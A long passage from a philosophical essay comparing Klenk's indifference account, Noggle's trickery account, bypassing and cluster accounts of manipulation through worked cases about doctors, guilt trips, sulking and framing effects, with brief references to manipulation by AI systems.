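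The functional version has a drawback, though. Saying that a certain aim doesn't explain a person's choice is much weaker than saying that they disregarded something, which is an attitude we can blame them for. A doctor might want a patient to understand the risks of an operation and give him a particular leaflet because it was at the top of the drawer. The aim of revealing reasons explains why she gave him a leaflet, but not why she gave him that one. Klenk insists that what matters is why someone chose the particular means, not why they decided to inform people at all. Taken literally, this would make the doctor a manipulator, which she clearly isn't. She cared whether the leaflet was informative, and would have put it back if it had been about a different operation.

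### Whether most selling is manipulation

A car salesman tells a hesitant buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in that car. He wants the buyer to feel proud, and he chose the line because it sells cars. Klenk counts this as manipulation even if the buyer sees through it. If manipulation had to stay hidden, whether the salesman had manipulated the buyer would depend on how alert the buyer was. Klenk also worries that victims would then seem at fault for not noticing, and that governments would educate the public when they should restrain manipulators.

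But suppose another salesman talks accurately about fuel consumption and would drop the subject the moment it stopped helping him sell cars. He is as indifferent as the first, and so is nearly everyone who sells for a living and chooses their words by results.

Klenk accepts that a great many economic transactions will count as manipulative. His main reply is that this needn't be a criticism, because "manipulative" doesn't mean "wrong". He holds that manipulation is wrong when the norms of the setting call for persuasion. Parents may manipulate small children, who don't yet grasp many reasons, but the older the children get, the more their parents owe them an explanation. Lovers may sometimes manipulate each other and have nothing to regret. In an earlier reply, in a note to the 2020 chapter, Klenk says that manipulating someone involves a "slight blemish" in many ordinary cases, since persuasion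 would have been preferable if it had worked equally well.

These replies protect the definition but make it less useful. A bakery that blows the smell of its bread into the street gives people a reason to go in, because the smell is evidence of fresh bread nearby. The smell of cookies in a house gives buyers no information about the house. Yet if the baker runs the fan only because it brings in customers, the baker and the person who scented the house both manipulate on Klenk's account. Most people would want to distinguish the two, which requires looking at what the smell shows people and not at why someone produced it.

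In 2024 Klenk himself listed over-breadth as a challenge that the view still faces, at least where it applies to AI systems.

### Mixed motives

People rarely have only one motive for choosing their words. A saleswoman may explain a car's running costs both because she wants her commission and because she likes her customers to know what they are buying. If any interest in results were enough to make someone a manipulator, almost everyone would be one, but if any interest in showing reasons were enough to excuse them, almost no one would be.

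Klenk's tentative answer is that the motive to reveal reasons must be a real cause of the choice, though it need not be the only motive or the main one. This means the influencer would still have chosen the method in a range of other circumstances. Manipulators may have the motive too, but they give it up too easily when something else would work better. He suggests that a regulator could compare the method the influencer picked with the available alternatives, some of which reveal reasons better than others.

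That seems a sensible way to gather evidence. If the saleswoman has a chart of running costs and a line about jealous neighbours, and usually uses the chart although the line sells more cars, she probably isn't indifferent. But it's unclear how robust her motive has to be. She might stick to the chart when the line would earn her slightly more, but abandon it in a month when she can't pay her rent. Robustness comes in degrees, while Klenk holds that an action either is manipulative or isn't. He would need a cut-off, and he can't derive one from the idea of indifference.

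### A true and fitting appeal

Suppose a charity that pays for cataract operations drafts two accurate letters, one about a real girl who can't see the blackboard and one about the clinic's finances. It sends each letter to a thousand people, finds that the one about the girl raises more, and sends that one to everybody else. The girl's situation warrants pity, and the letter says what an operation costs. A donor reads it, thinks that restoring a child's sight is worth the money, and gives.

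On Klenk's account, the charity's letter was manipulative if the charity would have sent whichever letter raised more money, however little that letter showed people about the reasons to give. It would be strange to tell the donor this, because she saw a good reason to give and gave for that reason.

Klenk accepts this kind of result. On his view, someone who sincerely tries to reveal reasons and fails isn't manipulating, while someone who has another aim and reveals reasons by chance is. He points out that we talk about deception in the same way, since a deceiver can accidentally leave people with a true belief. The comparison is fair for the charity, because we would still think badly of it if it tried to mislead its donors and accidentally told them the truth.

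The donor's case is less clear. Klenk holds that manipulating and being manipulated require separate theories, so he could say that the charity acted manipulatively but the donor wasn't manipulated. But this is hard to maintain on his own theory of being manipulated, under which someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Klenk argues that even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello could complain that he had come to a true belief in a bad way. If he had believed it because of a dream, his killing her would have been tragic but not manipulated.

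In Klenk's view, Iago acted unjustly because he violated norms about taking care to reveal reasons to others. If those norms also apply to charities, the charity committed a small injustice too, and that injustice may explain the donor's gift. If it does, the donor was manipulated after all. Klenk could avoid this conclusion by arguing that the charity's indifference explains why the donor received the letter but not why she gave.

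The charity's indifference matters to the donor because it gives her reason to be careful with its next letter, even if the one she has already received was beyond criticism. An organisation that chooses letters only by their results will send a misleading one as soon as that would raise more money.

### The zealot

Klenk's account, like Noggle's, does not count a sincere zealot as a manipulator. A man who believes that a minority is dangerous may choose a frightening picture because he thinks it shows his neighbours the truth. He cares about their reasons, though he is badly wrong about what they are.

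Klenk leaves open whether the ideal of revealing reasons depends on the reasons there really are or on those the influencer believes in. Even if it depends on the real reasons, the zealot wouldn't obviously count as a manipulator, because he would still be *trying* to live up to the ideal.

But a person can be sincere about a cause without caring how he wins people over to it. A zealot who is certain that he is right may feel free to use anything that works. If he picks the picture because it frightens people most, and would have picked a baseless rumour if that had frightened them more, he is indifferent in Klenk's sense however deeply he believes in the danger. So more zealots count as manipulators on this account than it first appears.

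### What it takes to reveal a reason

Klenk acknowledges that he still has to say more about the ideal that manipulators are indifferent to. Information alone isn't enough to meet it. He reports evidence that telling people an advertisement was personalised for them hardly changes their decisions, and concludes that revealing reasons to someone may take a serious effort to understand how they see things.

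Klenk's definition also leaves unclear whether creating a reason counts as revealing one. In his example, a mother manipulates her son Daniel by promising him chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. But she gives Daniel a reason to go to bed and tells him about it. Klenk must mean that she isn't showing him the reasons he already had, such as that he will be tired in the morning, but his definition doesn't include that restriction.

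In *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024), Ulrik Franke raises a political worry about Klenk's view. On that view, avoiding manipulation requires aiming to improve people's decision-making. Franke connects this with what Isaiah Berlin called positive liberty, which means living as one's higher self would choose. Berlin warned that rulers who promote this kind of liberty can easily go wrong, because they may claim to know people's higher selves better than the people do. Klenk replied that his view concerns how people should influence others, not what anyone should believe or want, and that calling something manipulative doesn't settle whether anyone should ban it. This answers the worry about telling people what to want, but a regulator who had to decide whether a message was *meant* to reveal reasons would still need some view about what the reasons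 were.

The most serious gap is that Klenk's second condition mentions only reasons for doing, thinking or feeling what the influencer wants, not reasons against. Priya's brother chose to send her the video about the fatal blood clot because it showed her a real reason to stop taking the drug, so he satisfies the condition. But he didn't mention how rare such clots are, or the migraines. If he left these out because they might have changed her mind, it would be natural to say that he manipulated her.

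Klenk could extend the condition to cover reasons against as well as reasons for, and his later discussion of the xenophobic advertisement does mention showing voters why they have *or lack* reasons to vote for someone. He would then have to say how much of the other side an honest speaker must include. A friend who shouts that your coat is on fire doesn't have to present the other side, but Priya's brother had all evening to find the figures.

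## Where the three accounts disagree about the same appeal

Colin has smoked for thirty years. A scan has found early lung disease. He has read and understood the hospital's letter about it, but he still smokes. At his next appointment, Dr Lowe tells him about a former patient whose lungs were once like his and who eventually could not cross a room without stopping for breath. Colin is frightened and decides to give up smoking.

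Whether stories like this usually make people stop smoking is a question for experiments. Here we can assume that it worked, and ask whether Dr Lowe manipulated him. That depends on details I haven't given yet, so here are six ways of filling them in:

1. *Honest warning.* Colin's fear is about as strong as the danger warrants. Dr Lowe tells the story because she thinks it will help him take in what the letter means.
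2. *Enrolment.* She tells the same story in the same words, but only because patients who hear it are more likely to join a stop-smoking programme that pays her a fee. The programme is good and worth its price.
3. *Sincere exaggeration.* She dwells on the man's last weeks until Colin is as frightened as someone with months to live. She thinks he should be, because she overestimates how fast the disease moves.
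4. *Deliberate exaggeration.* She frightens him just as much, knowing that the disease moves slowly, because she thinks only terror will make him stop.
5. *Unnoticed sound.* She wants Colin to take in the danger, and his fear ends up at the right strength. But part of it comes from a recording of laboured breathing, which she plays too quietly for him to notice.
6. *Petition.* She raises a fear of the right strength so that Colin will be too shaken to argue when she asks him to sign a petition against parking charges outside the surgery.

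We have to choose a version of each account to get verdicts. Bypassing accounts need two columns, one for influence that the target can't detect and one for influence that makes the target deliberate worse (Hanna's version), because either can occur without the other. The trickery column uses Noggle's 1996 definition, and the indifference column uses Klenk's from 2021. An asterisk marks a verdict that another version of the same account would reverse.

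| | Bypassing: hidden influence | Bypassing: worse deliberation | Trickery | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | No: he knows what is frightening him | No*: he deliberates better | No: she thinks this fear is appropriate | No: she chose the story to show him a reason |
| Enrolment | No*: the story and the fear are in the open | No: he deliberates just as well | No: she thinks this fear is appropriate | Yes: she chose the story for the sign-ups |
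| Sincere exaggeration | No: she conceals nothing | Yes*: he gives the danger too much weight | No*: she thinks this fear is appropriate | No: she is trying to show him the danger |
| Deliberate exaggeration | Yes: he can't tell that she is exaggerating | Yes: he gives the danger too much weight | Yes: she wants him more afraid than she thinks he should be | Yes*: she chose terror because it works |
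| Unnoticed sound | Yes: he can't tell that the sound affects him | No: he gives the danger its due weight | No: she thinks this fear is appropriate | No: she wants him to see the danger |
| Petition | Only if he can't easily tell that the fear is affecting him | Yes: the fear distorts an unrelated decision | Yes: his lungs stand out when they don't matter | Yes: the fear shows him no reason to sign |

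### Where the verdicts come from

The honest warning counts as manipulation only under the version of the bypassing account that treats any non-rational influence as manipulation. That version has the same problem with the father's question about the bicycle.

In the enrolment case, Colin has the same fear and reasons as in the honest warning, so Hanna's definition can't distinguish the two. Noggle's can't either, because Dr Lowe still thinks the fear is appropriate. Only her reason for choosing the story has changed, but on Klenk's account, manipulation depends on why the influencer chose a particular method. Belohrad's version of the hidden-influence view would also count the case as manipulation if Dr Lowe is concealing her real intention.

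A later definition of Gorin's leads to the same verdict as Klenk's. As Cohen quotes it, someone can manipulate you into doing what they believe you have good reason to do, if that reason isn't what motivates them. Cohen objects that an ulterior motive matters in some conversations and not in others. In his example, David tells Dina, truthfully, that she would meet useful people at a party, but he is hoping that her friend will come if she does. Cohen thinks David manipulates Dina if he sought her out, knowing that she was interested in him, but not if she had asked him whether she should go.

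Dr Lowe's fee might likewise matter less if Colin had asked her how bad the disease could get, but I doubt the difference would be large, because patients rely on doctors no matter who raises the subject.

Versions of the same account differ on sincere exaggeration. Hanna's definition requires the doctor to use non-rational means intentionally, but she needn't intend to make Colin's deliberation worse. Renzo's definition requires her to intend that Colin fall short in his deliberation, so she doesn't manipulate him. Trickery accounts also differ, since inducing the fear counts as manipulation by Hanna's objective standard but not by Noggle's.

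The accounts agree that deliberate exaggeration is manipulative, though not all of them reach that verdict easily. Gorin objects that Noggle's theory overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator wants people to do what she thinks they have good reason to do. But Noggle's theory includes ideals for emotions as well as desires. Dr Lowe thinks that Colin should stop smoking, but also that he shouldn't be as frightened as she is trying to make him, so she is still leading him astray. Barnhill's clause about self-interest doesn't exempt her either, since excessive fear is *typically* bad for people.

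Klenk's account fits this case less well, because Dr Lowe is more like a liar than a bullshitter. She has thought carefully about how afraid Colin should be in order to make him more afraid than that, and "disregards" is an odd word for this. Klenk's later formulation fits better, because it depends only on whether the aim of revealing reasons explains her choice of method, and that aim plainly doesn't explain it.

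Deliberate exaggeration might still be justified. Gorin describes a doctor who words the odds so that a severely depressed patient makes the choice she would endorse if she weren't depressed. He calls this manipulation but thinks it isn't wrong at all, because the patient isn't responding to reasons well enough and has good reason, from her own point of view, to make that choice. Colin's case would be similar if he wanted to stop but addiction had left him unable to act on any reason to do so. But he understood the letter, and Dr Lowe could have tried an honest warning first.

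In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) asks what has to be hidden under the hidden-influence view, and the unnoticed sound raises the same question. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way someone produced the influence. Colin knows that Dr Lowe wants him to stop smoking, and only the mechanism is hidden from him. Klenk also points out that people fail to notice many influences that nobody is hiding, such as a nurse's work during an operation. That point doesn't excuse Dr Lowe, who chose the volume so that Colin wouldn't notice the sound.

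Noggle would probably call the sound non-rational counselling, since it moves Colin towards the fear he should have. Cohen argues that influence can be manipulative even if it leaves people in an ideal state. His example is Freud's account of transference, in which a patient redirects childhood love towards the therapist, who uses it to uncover what the patient is trying to hide. The patient may benefit, but Cohen thinks the process is clearly manipulative. If Cohen is right, Noggle's definition also leaves out something relevant to whether the sound is manipulative.

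The petition is the easiest case. Colin's fear is an *incidental emotion*, one caused by something unrelated to the decision it affects. Jack also relied on an incidental emotion when he used Jill's worry about her job to win an argument about the holidays.

### The same questions about hope

Suppose a recruiter for a clinical trial is talking to Ines, whose cancer has stopped responding to treatment. The trial drug helps 5% of patients (an invented figure). The recruiter tells her this and describes a woman who was just as ill and is now back at work.

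The verdicts mostly follow the same pattern:

- If he tells the story to help Ines see what a 1-in-20 chance could mean for her, he doesn't manipulate her on any of the four definitions in the table.
- If he tells it only to fill places in the trial, he manipulates her on Klenk's definition but not on Hanna's or Noggle's.
- If he makes her feel almost sure of recovery, Hanna's definition counts this as manipulation whether or not he shares her confidence. Noggle's counts it only if he doesn't. Klenk's asks whether he was trying to show her a reason to join.
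- If cheerful music lifts her hope to a suitable level without her noticing, the hidden-influence view is the one most likely to object.
- If he makes her hopeful about her son's job application and then hands her the consent form, the verdicts are the same as for the petition.

But it is harder to say when hope is excessive. Noggle's rule is that hope suits someone who wants something and believes it is true or likely. An outcome with a 5% chance isn't likely, so by this rule Ines shouldn't hope for it at all, and a recruiter who accepted the rule would manipulate her by encouraging any hope. The matching rule for fear would make it inappropriate to fear an operation that kills one patient in twenty. Noggle offers these only as rough generalisations, and they seem too strict.

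If the mistake is expecting a recovery rather than hoping for one, a defender of a trickery account could say that the recruiter manipulates Ines when he tries to make her overestimate the odds. If he states the figure clearly and checks that she has understood it, he is hard to fault even if she leaves elated.

The verdict also matters more in practice here, because the trial needs Ines's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation undermines valid consent. On Klenk's account, a recruiter who cares only about filling places manipulates Ines even if she understands the odds perfectly. It would be strange to treat her consent as invalid for that reason. Klenk could appeal to his separate theory of *being manipulated*, but then a hospital checking her consent would need to know more than whether the recruiter acted manipulatively.

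### Whether one account could absorb the others

Three of Colin's cases produce most of the disagreement, and each isolates a different factor. The enrolment case isolates the doctor's choice of means, the sincere exaggeration isolates the state Colin ends up in, and the unnoticed sound isolates how he gets there. Cohen similarly distinguishes the process of influence from its outcome, with intention as a third dimension, and argues that neither process nor outcome alone can determine whether an influence is manipulative.

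A trickery account could treat the enrolment case like the case of the politician who defended the environment only to win votes, because Colin falsely believes that Dr Lowe has only his health in mind.

Now suppose a sign in the waiting room lists the fee, and Colin has read it. He is no longer mistaken about anything, but Dr Lowe is as indifferent as before, so Klenk's verdict stays the same. The accusation seems much weaker to me with the sign there. If it is weaker, the trickery account can explain most of what made the case persuasive.

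Noggle's view could also explain the unnoticed sound if it added that an emotion should rest on evidence as well as be the right strength. Part of Colin's fear comes from a recording that would have made him uneasy even if his lungs were healthy. The description of his resulting state would then have to include how the fear was produced. That is a real change to Noggle's view, though it fits Dow's requirement that people have grounds for the emotions that persuade them.

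The sound is difficult for an indifference account because Dr Lowe means well. Klenk can ask why someone who wanted Colin to see a reason would choose a means he couldn't examine. Her choice is good evidence of indifference but not proof, since she may sincerely think the sound will make him attend to the letter. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) combines Klenk's view with the hidden-influence view, arguing that people also manipulate when they focus on the outcome and neglect whether their influence is hidden. On this view, a doctor who wanted only the result and never considered whether Colin could hear the recording would also manipulate him.

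Sincere exaggeration is the hardest of the three cases for Klenk and Noggle, because they judge the influencer, and Colin's complaint is about his fear. Klenk's account can partly support that complaint. A doctor who cared whether Colin saw his real reasons would have looked up how fast the disease progresses. If Dr Lowe never did, she was somewhat indifferent, though sincere, and Klenk's older word "negligent" fits her. If she did look it up and the textbook was wrong, Klenk and Noggle would both clear her of manipulation. I think they would be right, even though Colin would be just as frightened.

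Bypassing accounts have the most trouble with the enrolment case. Neither Colin's deliberation nor his awareness of what is influencing him has changed, so a bypassing theorist would have to add a condition about motives. Gorin's later definition does something like this by listing four conditions, any one of which makes non-coercive influence manipulative. Cohen replies that people can't tell from the list which condition to apply in a given conversation, so they rely on an understanding of manipulation they already had.

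### Whether there is a line to find

Some philosophers conclude that "manipulation" can't be defined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word has *combinatorial vagueness*. It is connected with several features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, playing on non-rational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation, but none of them is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative.

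Cohen's 2025 book develops this into a theory of manipulation as a *cluster concept*. Cohen lists ten criteria:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- how intense that intention is
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
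- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little influence people would expect in that setting

The more of these features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. The petition has most of them. Dr Lowe exploits Colin's fear for her own purposes, and people don't expect a doctor to do that over parking charges. The enrolment case has fewer, mainly that she acts for her own sake and uses Colin to earn a fee. The sound is hidden and unexpected, but she plays it for his benefit. This would explain why the petition seems clearly manipulative, while people could reasonably disagree about the other two.

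In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), Cohen connects the criteria through the metaphor of *mechanification*, or operating a person as if they were a machine. He calls this the essence of manipulation but denies that it is necessarily disrespectful. That seems right, because a friend who cures your hiccups by jumping out at you is briefly treating you as a mechanism, and you would probably thank them.

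The cluster view fits ordinary usage better than any of the definitions, but it is less helpful when people disagree. Cohen thinks we *perceive* whether a combination of features amounts to manipulation. If Colin's wife sees manipulation in the enrolment case and Dr Lowe doesn't, they can use the criteria to work out what to argue about, but not how much each criterion counts. Klenk treats manipulation as all or nothing and thinks only its moral evaluation varies.

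Even if Cohen is right about the concept, rules still need a threshold. Driving gets gradually more dangerous as speed increases, but a speed limit has to be a number. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture our ordinary concept of manipulation, but he proposes a legal right against some forms of it. He argues that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

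People set the threshold for manipulation in different places. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) requires proof of harm, beyond a social or institutional wrong, before manipulation counts as a legal wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures manipulation using a working definition on which manipulators deliberately circumvent or degrade someone's capacity to reason and so induce a faulty mental state. The enrolment case would probably meet neither standard. The petition is the clearest case of the six, but it might not meet the harm test, since Colin gives up only a signature. A very low threshold would catch every case, but Klenk warns that if designers work with too broad a concept of manipulation, it may overburden their products with requirements.

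Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Dr Lowe's hospital could do this with three narrow rules: disclose any fee, give the patient's own odds along with any story about someone else, and play nothing that patients can't hear. Without mentioning manipulation, these rules would cover the enrolment, both exaggerations and the sound, but the hospital would need a fourth rule for the petition.

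## Guilt, sulking and reasons the speaker creates

Colin had lung disease regardless of what Dr Lowe said about it. Other appeals mention a reason that depends on the speaker. Whether "It will break my heart" gives you a reason to stay depends on what the speaker will feel, and sometimes on what they choose to do.

Anne Barnhill gives a fairly mild example of a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together he keeps saying, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and thinks she ought to feel that way for worrying her parents so much. She does feel guilty, and she cancels.

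If Mike is telling the truth, Janice has some reason not to go. Her parents' fear may be far too strong for the danger, but a week of terror would still be bad for them. Mike's remarks also create a second reason. Janice can now expect to feel guilty in New York, which would make the holiday worse even if she has nothing to feel guilty about.

### Mike and the three accounts

Barnhill says that guilt trips like Mike's can be "plain as the day". Klenk uses the case to argue against Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation is hidden influence. He adds that Janice may know exactly why her father is putting on a show, and would probably react the same way if he admitted it.

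Under Hanna's version of the bypassing account, the question is whether the guilt made Janice deliberate worse. If she compared a week's pleasure with a week of her parents' misery and decided the trip wasn't worth it, it's hard to say where she went wrong. If she felt too guilty to think of ringing home every evening, then it did make her deliberate worse. But how much weight she should have given her parents' distress depends on what adult children owe their parents, and families disagree about that.

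On Noggle's 1996 definition, Mike doesn't manipulate Janice, because he thinks extreme guilt is appropriate. By an objective standard he probably does, since an adult doesn't wrong her parents by taking a holiday in a big city. Their distress calls for concern and perhaps a phone call, not extreme guilt. But if Janice had felt only appropriate concern, and had cancelled because she couldn't face another weekend like this one, Mike would still have worn her down even though none of her emotions were faulty.

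Klenk counts Mike as a manipulator, but it isn't obvious that Mike fits Klenk's definition. Mike does show Janice a reason, and he may have chosen his words to make her see what the trip would do to her parents. The repetition is the best evidence against him, since by Sunday she can hardly have missed the point. But people also repeat themselves to someone who seems to have heard without taking it in. It would help to know what Mike would have done if Janice had said on Friday evening, "I know you'll be frightened, I've thought about it, and I'm going." If he only wanted her to take her parents' fear seriously, he could have stopped there.

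Even then, Klenk's condition doesn't restrict where the reason comes from, though his verdict on the bedtime chocolate suggests that only reasons that existed before the influence should count. Under that rule, Mike could cite the fear he had before he spoke, but not Janice's prospect of a miserable holiday.

### Hansel's sulk

Mike presumably can't help being afraid. Hansel, in one of Noggle's examples, has more control. He wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They agree that taking turns is fair, and last time they went where Hansel wanted, but he sulks anyway.

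In Noggle's view, Hansel is playing on Gretel's sympathy so that she gives his preference more weight than she should when it's her turn to choose. He isn't trying to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he would like to eat.

The turn-taking rule matters in the example because it gives us a standard that Hansel himself accepts. Without it, we would have to decide how much one person's craving for noodles should count against another's craving for falafel. Because Hansel accepts the rule, he also can't easily claim to be sincere. Noggle says some people who sulk, including many children, really believe they are entitled to the attention they want. He calls them selfish but not manipulative, for the same reason he doesn't count the sincere racist as a manipulator.

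But Noggle's explanation covers only one way the sulk might work. Gretel may feel no sympathy for Hansel. She may think that he is being childish, that his preference counts for nothing tonight, and that Chinese food with a cheerful Hansel would still be nicer than Lebanese food with a silent one. If so, she gives his preference the weight it deserves, and she agrees to Chinese food because he has made the Lebanese meal worse.

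The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related puzzle about the distinction some philosophers draw between manipulating a person's mind and manipulating their situation. Irving threatens to withdraw his friendship if Tonya keeps to her plan. The threat seems to change Tonya's situation, because she can no longer have both her plan and her friend. Yet it also seems to work on her mind at least as directly as Iago's trick of dropping a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. Saying that Hansel "only" changed Gretel's options is similarly incomplete, because he changed them by directing his misery at her.

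### Manipulation as pressure

Pressure accounts describe the unsympathetic Gretel better, since they don't require her to be mistaken about anything. Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient, who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor, needn't be mistaken either. Refusing wouldn't be overwhelmingly difficult, but resisting someone with a doctor's authority is awkward.

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) add a condition about the influencer's aim. As the encyclopedia quotes them, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer mainly intends to engineer agreement by putting pressure on what they take to be the "manipulable features" of someone's motivation, rather than to convince that person in good faith that an action fits the person's own assessment of the outcomes. Coercion uses incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them.

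Hansel easily meets Kligman and Culver's condition. It is less clear whether Mike does, because he may sincerely believe that his daughter would stay at home if she understood how frightened her parents would be. The same doubt about his motives came up under Klenk's account.

The amount of pressure someone applies doesn't seem to determine whether they are being manipulative. Cohen imagines a gang member who will beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer harder to resist, but people normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative. The kind of loss also matters. Withdrawing encouragement from someone is more likely to seem manipulative than withdrawing their welfare support, even if losing the encouragement would hurt them more.

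A scale of pressure also doesn't explain why a sulk and a lie, which work so differently, should both be manipulation. On Noggle's 2025 Mistake Account, the sulker induces a mistake just as the liar does, by getting someone to act from weakness of will, or *akrasia*, which means doing one thing while judging that another would be better. Suppose Gretel thinks she ought to hold out, because giving in will teach Hansel that sulking works, but the silence in the car is so unpleasant that she says, "Fine, Chinese." Noggle's proposal describes this familiar kind of weakness well.

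Manipulative pressure may not always work like this, according to the encyclopedia. Cohen uses a case from Barnhill to criticise an earlier version of the proposal. Your partner wants to take the family camping and you don't. While you are still discussing it, your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and you correctly judge that it's now better to go than to disappoint them. Your partner has pressured you, but you aren't being weak-willed, because you're doing what you think best in the situation your partner created.

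In 1996, Noggle might not have counted this case as manipulation. He distinguished manipulation from changing someone's circumstances, which he compared to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. But Cohen points out that Noggle's later work counts some changes to people's surroundings as manipulation, including where a cafeteria puts the salad, so it would be awkward to exclude the children's cheering.

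In another of Cohen's examples, you are dithering between two options, and a friend can see that you will end up choosing the first, which is plainly better for you. Worried that you'll miss your chance, the friend hurries and prods you until you shout that you'll take it. The friend has pressured you into a choice that is right by your own standards. Cohen thinks that a well-adjusted person sometimes gives way to others without calculating whether it's worth resisting, and that this isn't always a mistake.

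The camping case seems to be the stronger objection, because some people would call the prodding friend merely annoying. Hansel's sulk raises a similar difficulty. If manipulative pressure has to work through weakness of will, then his sulk manipulates Gretel if she gives in against her better judgement, but not if she calmly decides that one dinner isn't worth a quarrel. Hansel does the same thing in both cases, and he probably neither knows nor cares why she gives in.

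### Where the line might fall

Whether an appeal is manipulative doesn't seem to depend on whether the speaker could easily withdraw the unpleasant consequence. That test fits Hansel, who could cheer up before they reached the restaurant, and Mike, who can't stop being afraid just by deciding to. But a woman who tells her brother that he can't borrow her car again until he starts refilling the tank could change her mind at any moment, and few people would call her manipulative. The camping partner does seem manipulative, but can't undo the children's disappointment once they have cheered.

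It seems more promising to ask whether the speaker created the downside *in order to* influence the decision. Hansel and the camping partner did, but Mike didn't create his fear for that purpose. The car owner also hopes to influence her brother, but she would have a reason to keep the car even if he never changed, since she'd stop paying for his petrol. Sulking would only make Hansel's evening worse if it had no effect on Gretel.

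This can't be the whole answer, because a parking fine also exists mainly for its effect on drivers. But a council is entitled to set fines and does so openly under a rule, while Hansel is using his mood to get round a rule he agreed to. The test also misses people who exploit distress they really feel and didn't create to influence anyone. After a break-up, for example, a man who is sleepless and miserable may send his former girlfriend hourly reports of it so that she'll come back.

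A different approach is to ask whether the guilt matches a real wrong. This explains much of Mike's case. He has a fact that would justify concern, but he uses it to produce guilt, as if frightening someone were the same as wronging them. Janice could accept everything he says about his fear without accepting that she has wronged him.

But guilt can be fitting even when the speaker created the reason for it. Suppose Tonya's mother can't manage alone, and Tonya and her brother have agreed to share the cost of a carer while Tonya works abroad. A week before she flies, her brother pulls out because he wants her to stay. He tells her, truthfully, that if she goes now their mother will be on her own. Leaving without making other arrangements would be wrong, so Tonya's guilt at the thought of it fits, and she has a strong reason to stay. Her brother created that reason by breaking his promise.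 By checking whether her guilt fits, Tonya can work out what she now ought to do about her mother, but to see what is wrong with her brother's appeal she has to ask how the situation came about.

### "I would be hurt if you left"

Irving might say this to Tonya sincerely, without manipulating her. If he would be hurt whether or not he mentioned it, he is telling her something friends usually want to know. Keeping quiet could even mislead her. She might assume he doesn't mind, go abroad without a proper goodbye, and later wish he had told her.

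Irving could use the same words to announce that he will sulk. Cohen says that "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" can likewise remind someone of the consequences of a choice, put pressure on them, or intimidate them, depending on how the two people understand each other. If Irving tends to stop speaking to friends for weeks when they disappoint him, Tonya will reasonably hear "I would be hurt" as a warning that he will stop speaking to her.

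We can learn more from what he does next than from the sentence. Suppose Tonya answers, "I know, and I'm sorry, but I've decided to go." An honest Irving may well stay hurt, and may need time to himself. He doesn't have to pretend to be happy for her. But he has no reason to make the hurt more visible when she wavers, or to drop it the moment she gives in. If his hurt follows her decision that closely, he is probably showing it to change her mind. With a companion chatbot that pleads with its user to stay, we would first have to ask whether it has any hurt to report.

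Irving may not be able to tell which kind of hurt he feels. He might believe he is only being open about his feelings, while his friends have noticed that he talks about them only when he wants something.

### Joan's presents

Kate Manne's Joan is in a similar position. She gives her relatives lavish presents that seem meant to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend this. Her presents also create a reason. Relatives who had no particular obligation to ring her on Sunday now owe her at least a thank-you, and a short one will seem ungrateful if the present was an expensive watch.

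Joan seems to believe her relatives owe her more attention, which would make her one of the sincere sulkers Noggle doesn't count as manipulators. Baron and Klenk can count her as one more easily, since neither thinks manipulators have to be aware of what they are doing. Manne goes further and suggests people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention could deny that Joan manipulates anyone. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the collection that contains Barnhill's paper, she says that whether manipulation has to be intentional "depends upon who you ask". One problem with requiring a conscious intention is that small children and people with certain personality disorders often behave in ways that others call manipulative, and the encyclopedia notes that it would be odd to say they can't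 be manipulative.

Dropping the aim altogether would be just as odd. Imagine another aunt, Ruth, who gives equally lavish presents because she likes choosing them. Her nephews feel guilty about how rarely they visit, but she isn't manipulating them. The difference between the two women should show up over time. Ruth would be pleased with a warm letter of thanks that doesn't mention a visit. If such a letter hurts Joan, and her presents get bigger when her relatives ring less often, then the presents are probably for getting attention, whatever she tells herself.

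## Whether a choice of frame gives information or exploits an error

Hansel and Joan changed other people's situations, which gave those people new reasons. Someone can also influence a decision without changing the situation, by choosing how to describe it. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Each statement follows from the other, but patients may respond to them differently. Whether the surgeon manipulates the patient by choosing the more reassuring wording depends partly on why wording affects patients' responses, and researchers disagree about that.

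### The disease problem and the lung cancer study

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known framing experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. A group of 152 students had these options:

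- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: there is a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 people and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

In this group, 72% chose Program A. Another 155 students read the same story with different descriptions:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: there is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

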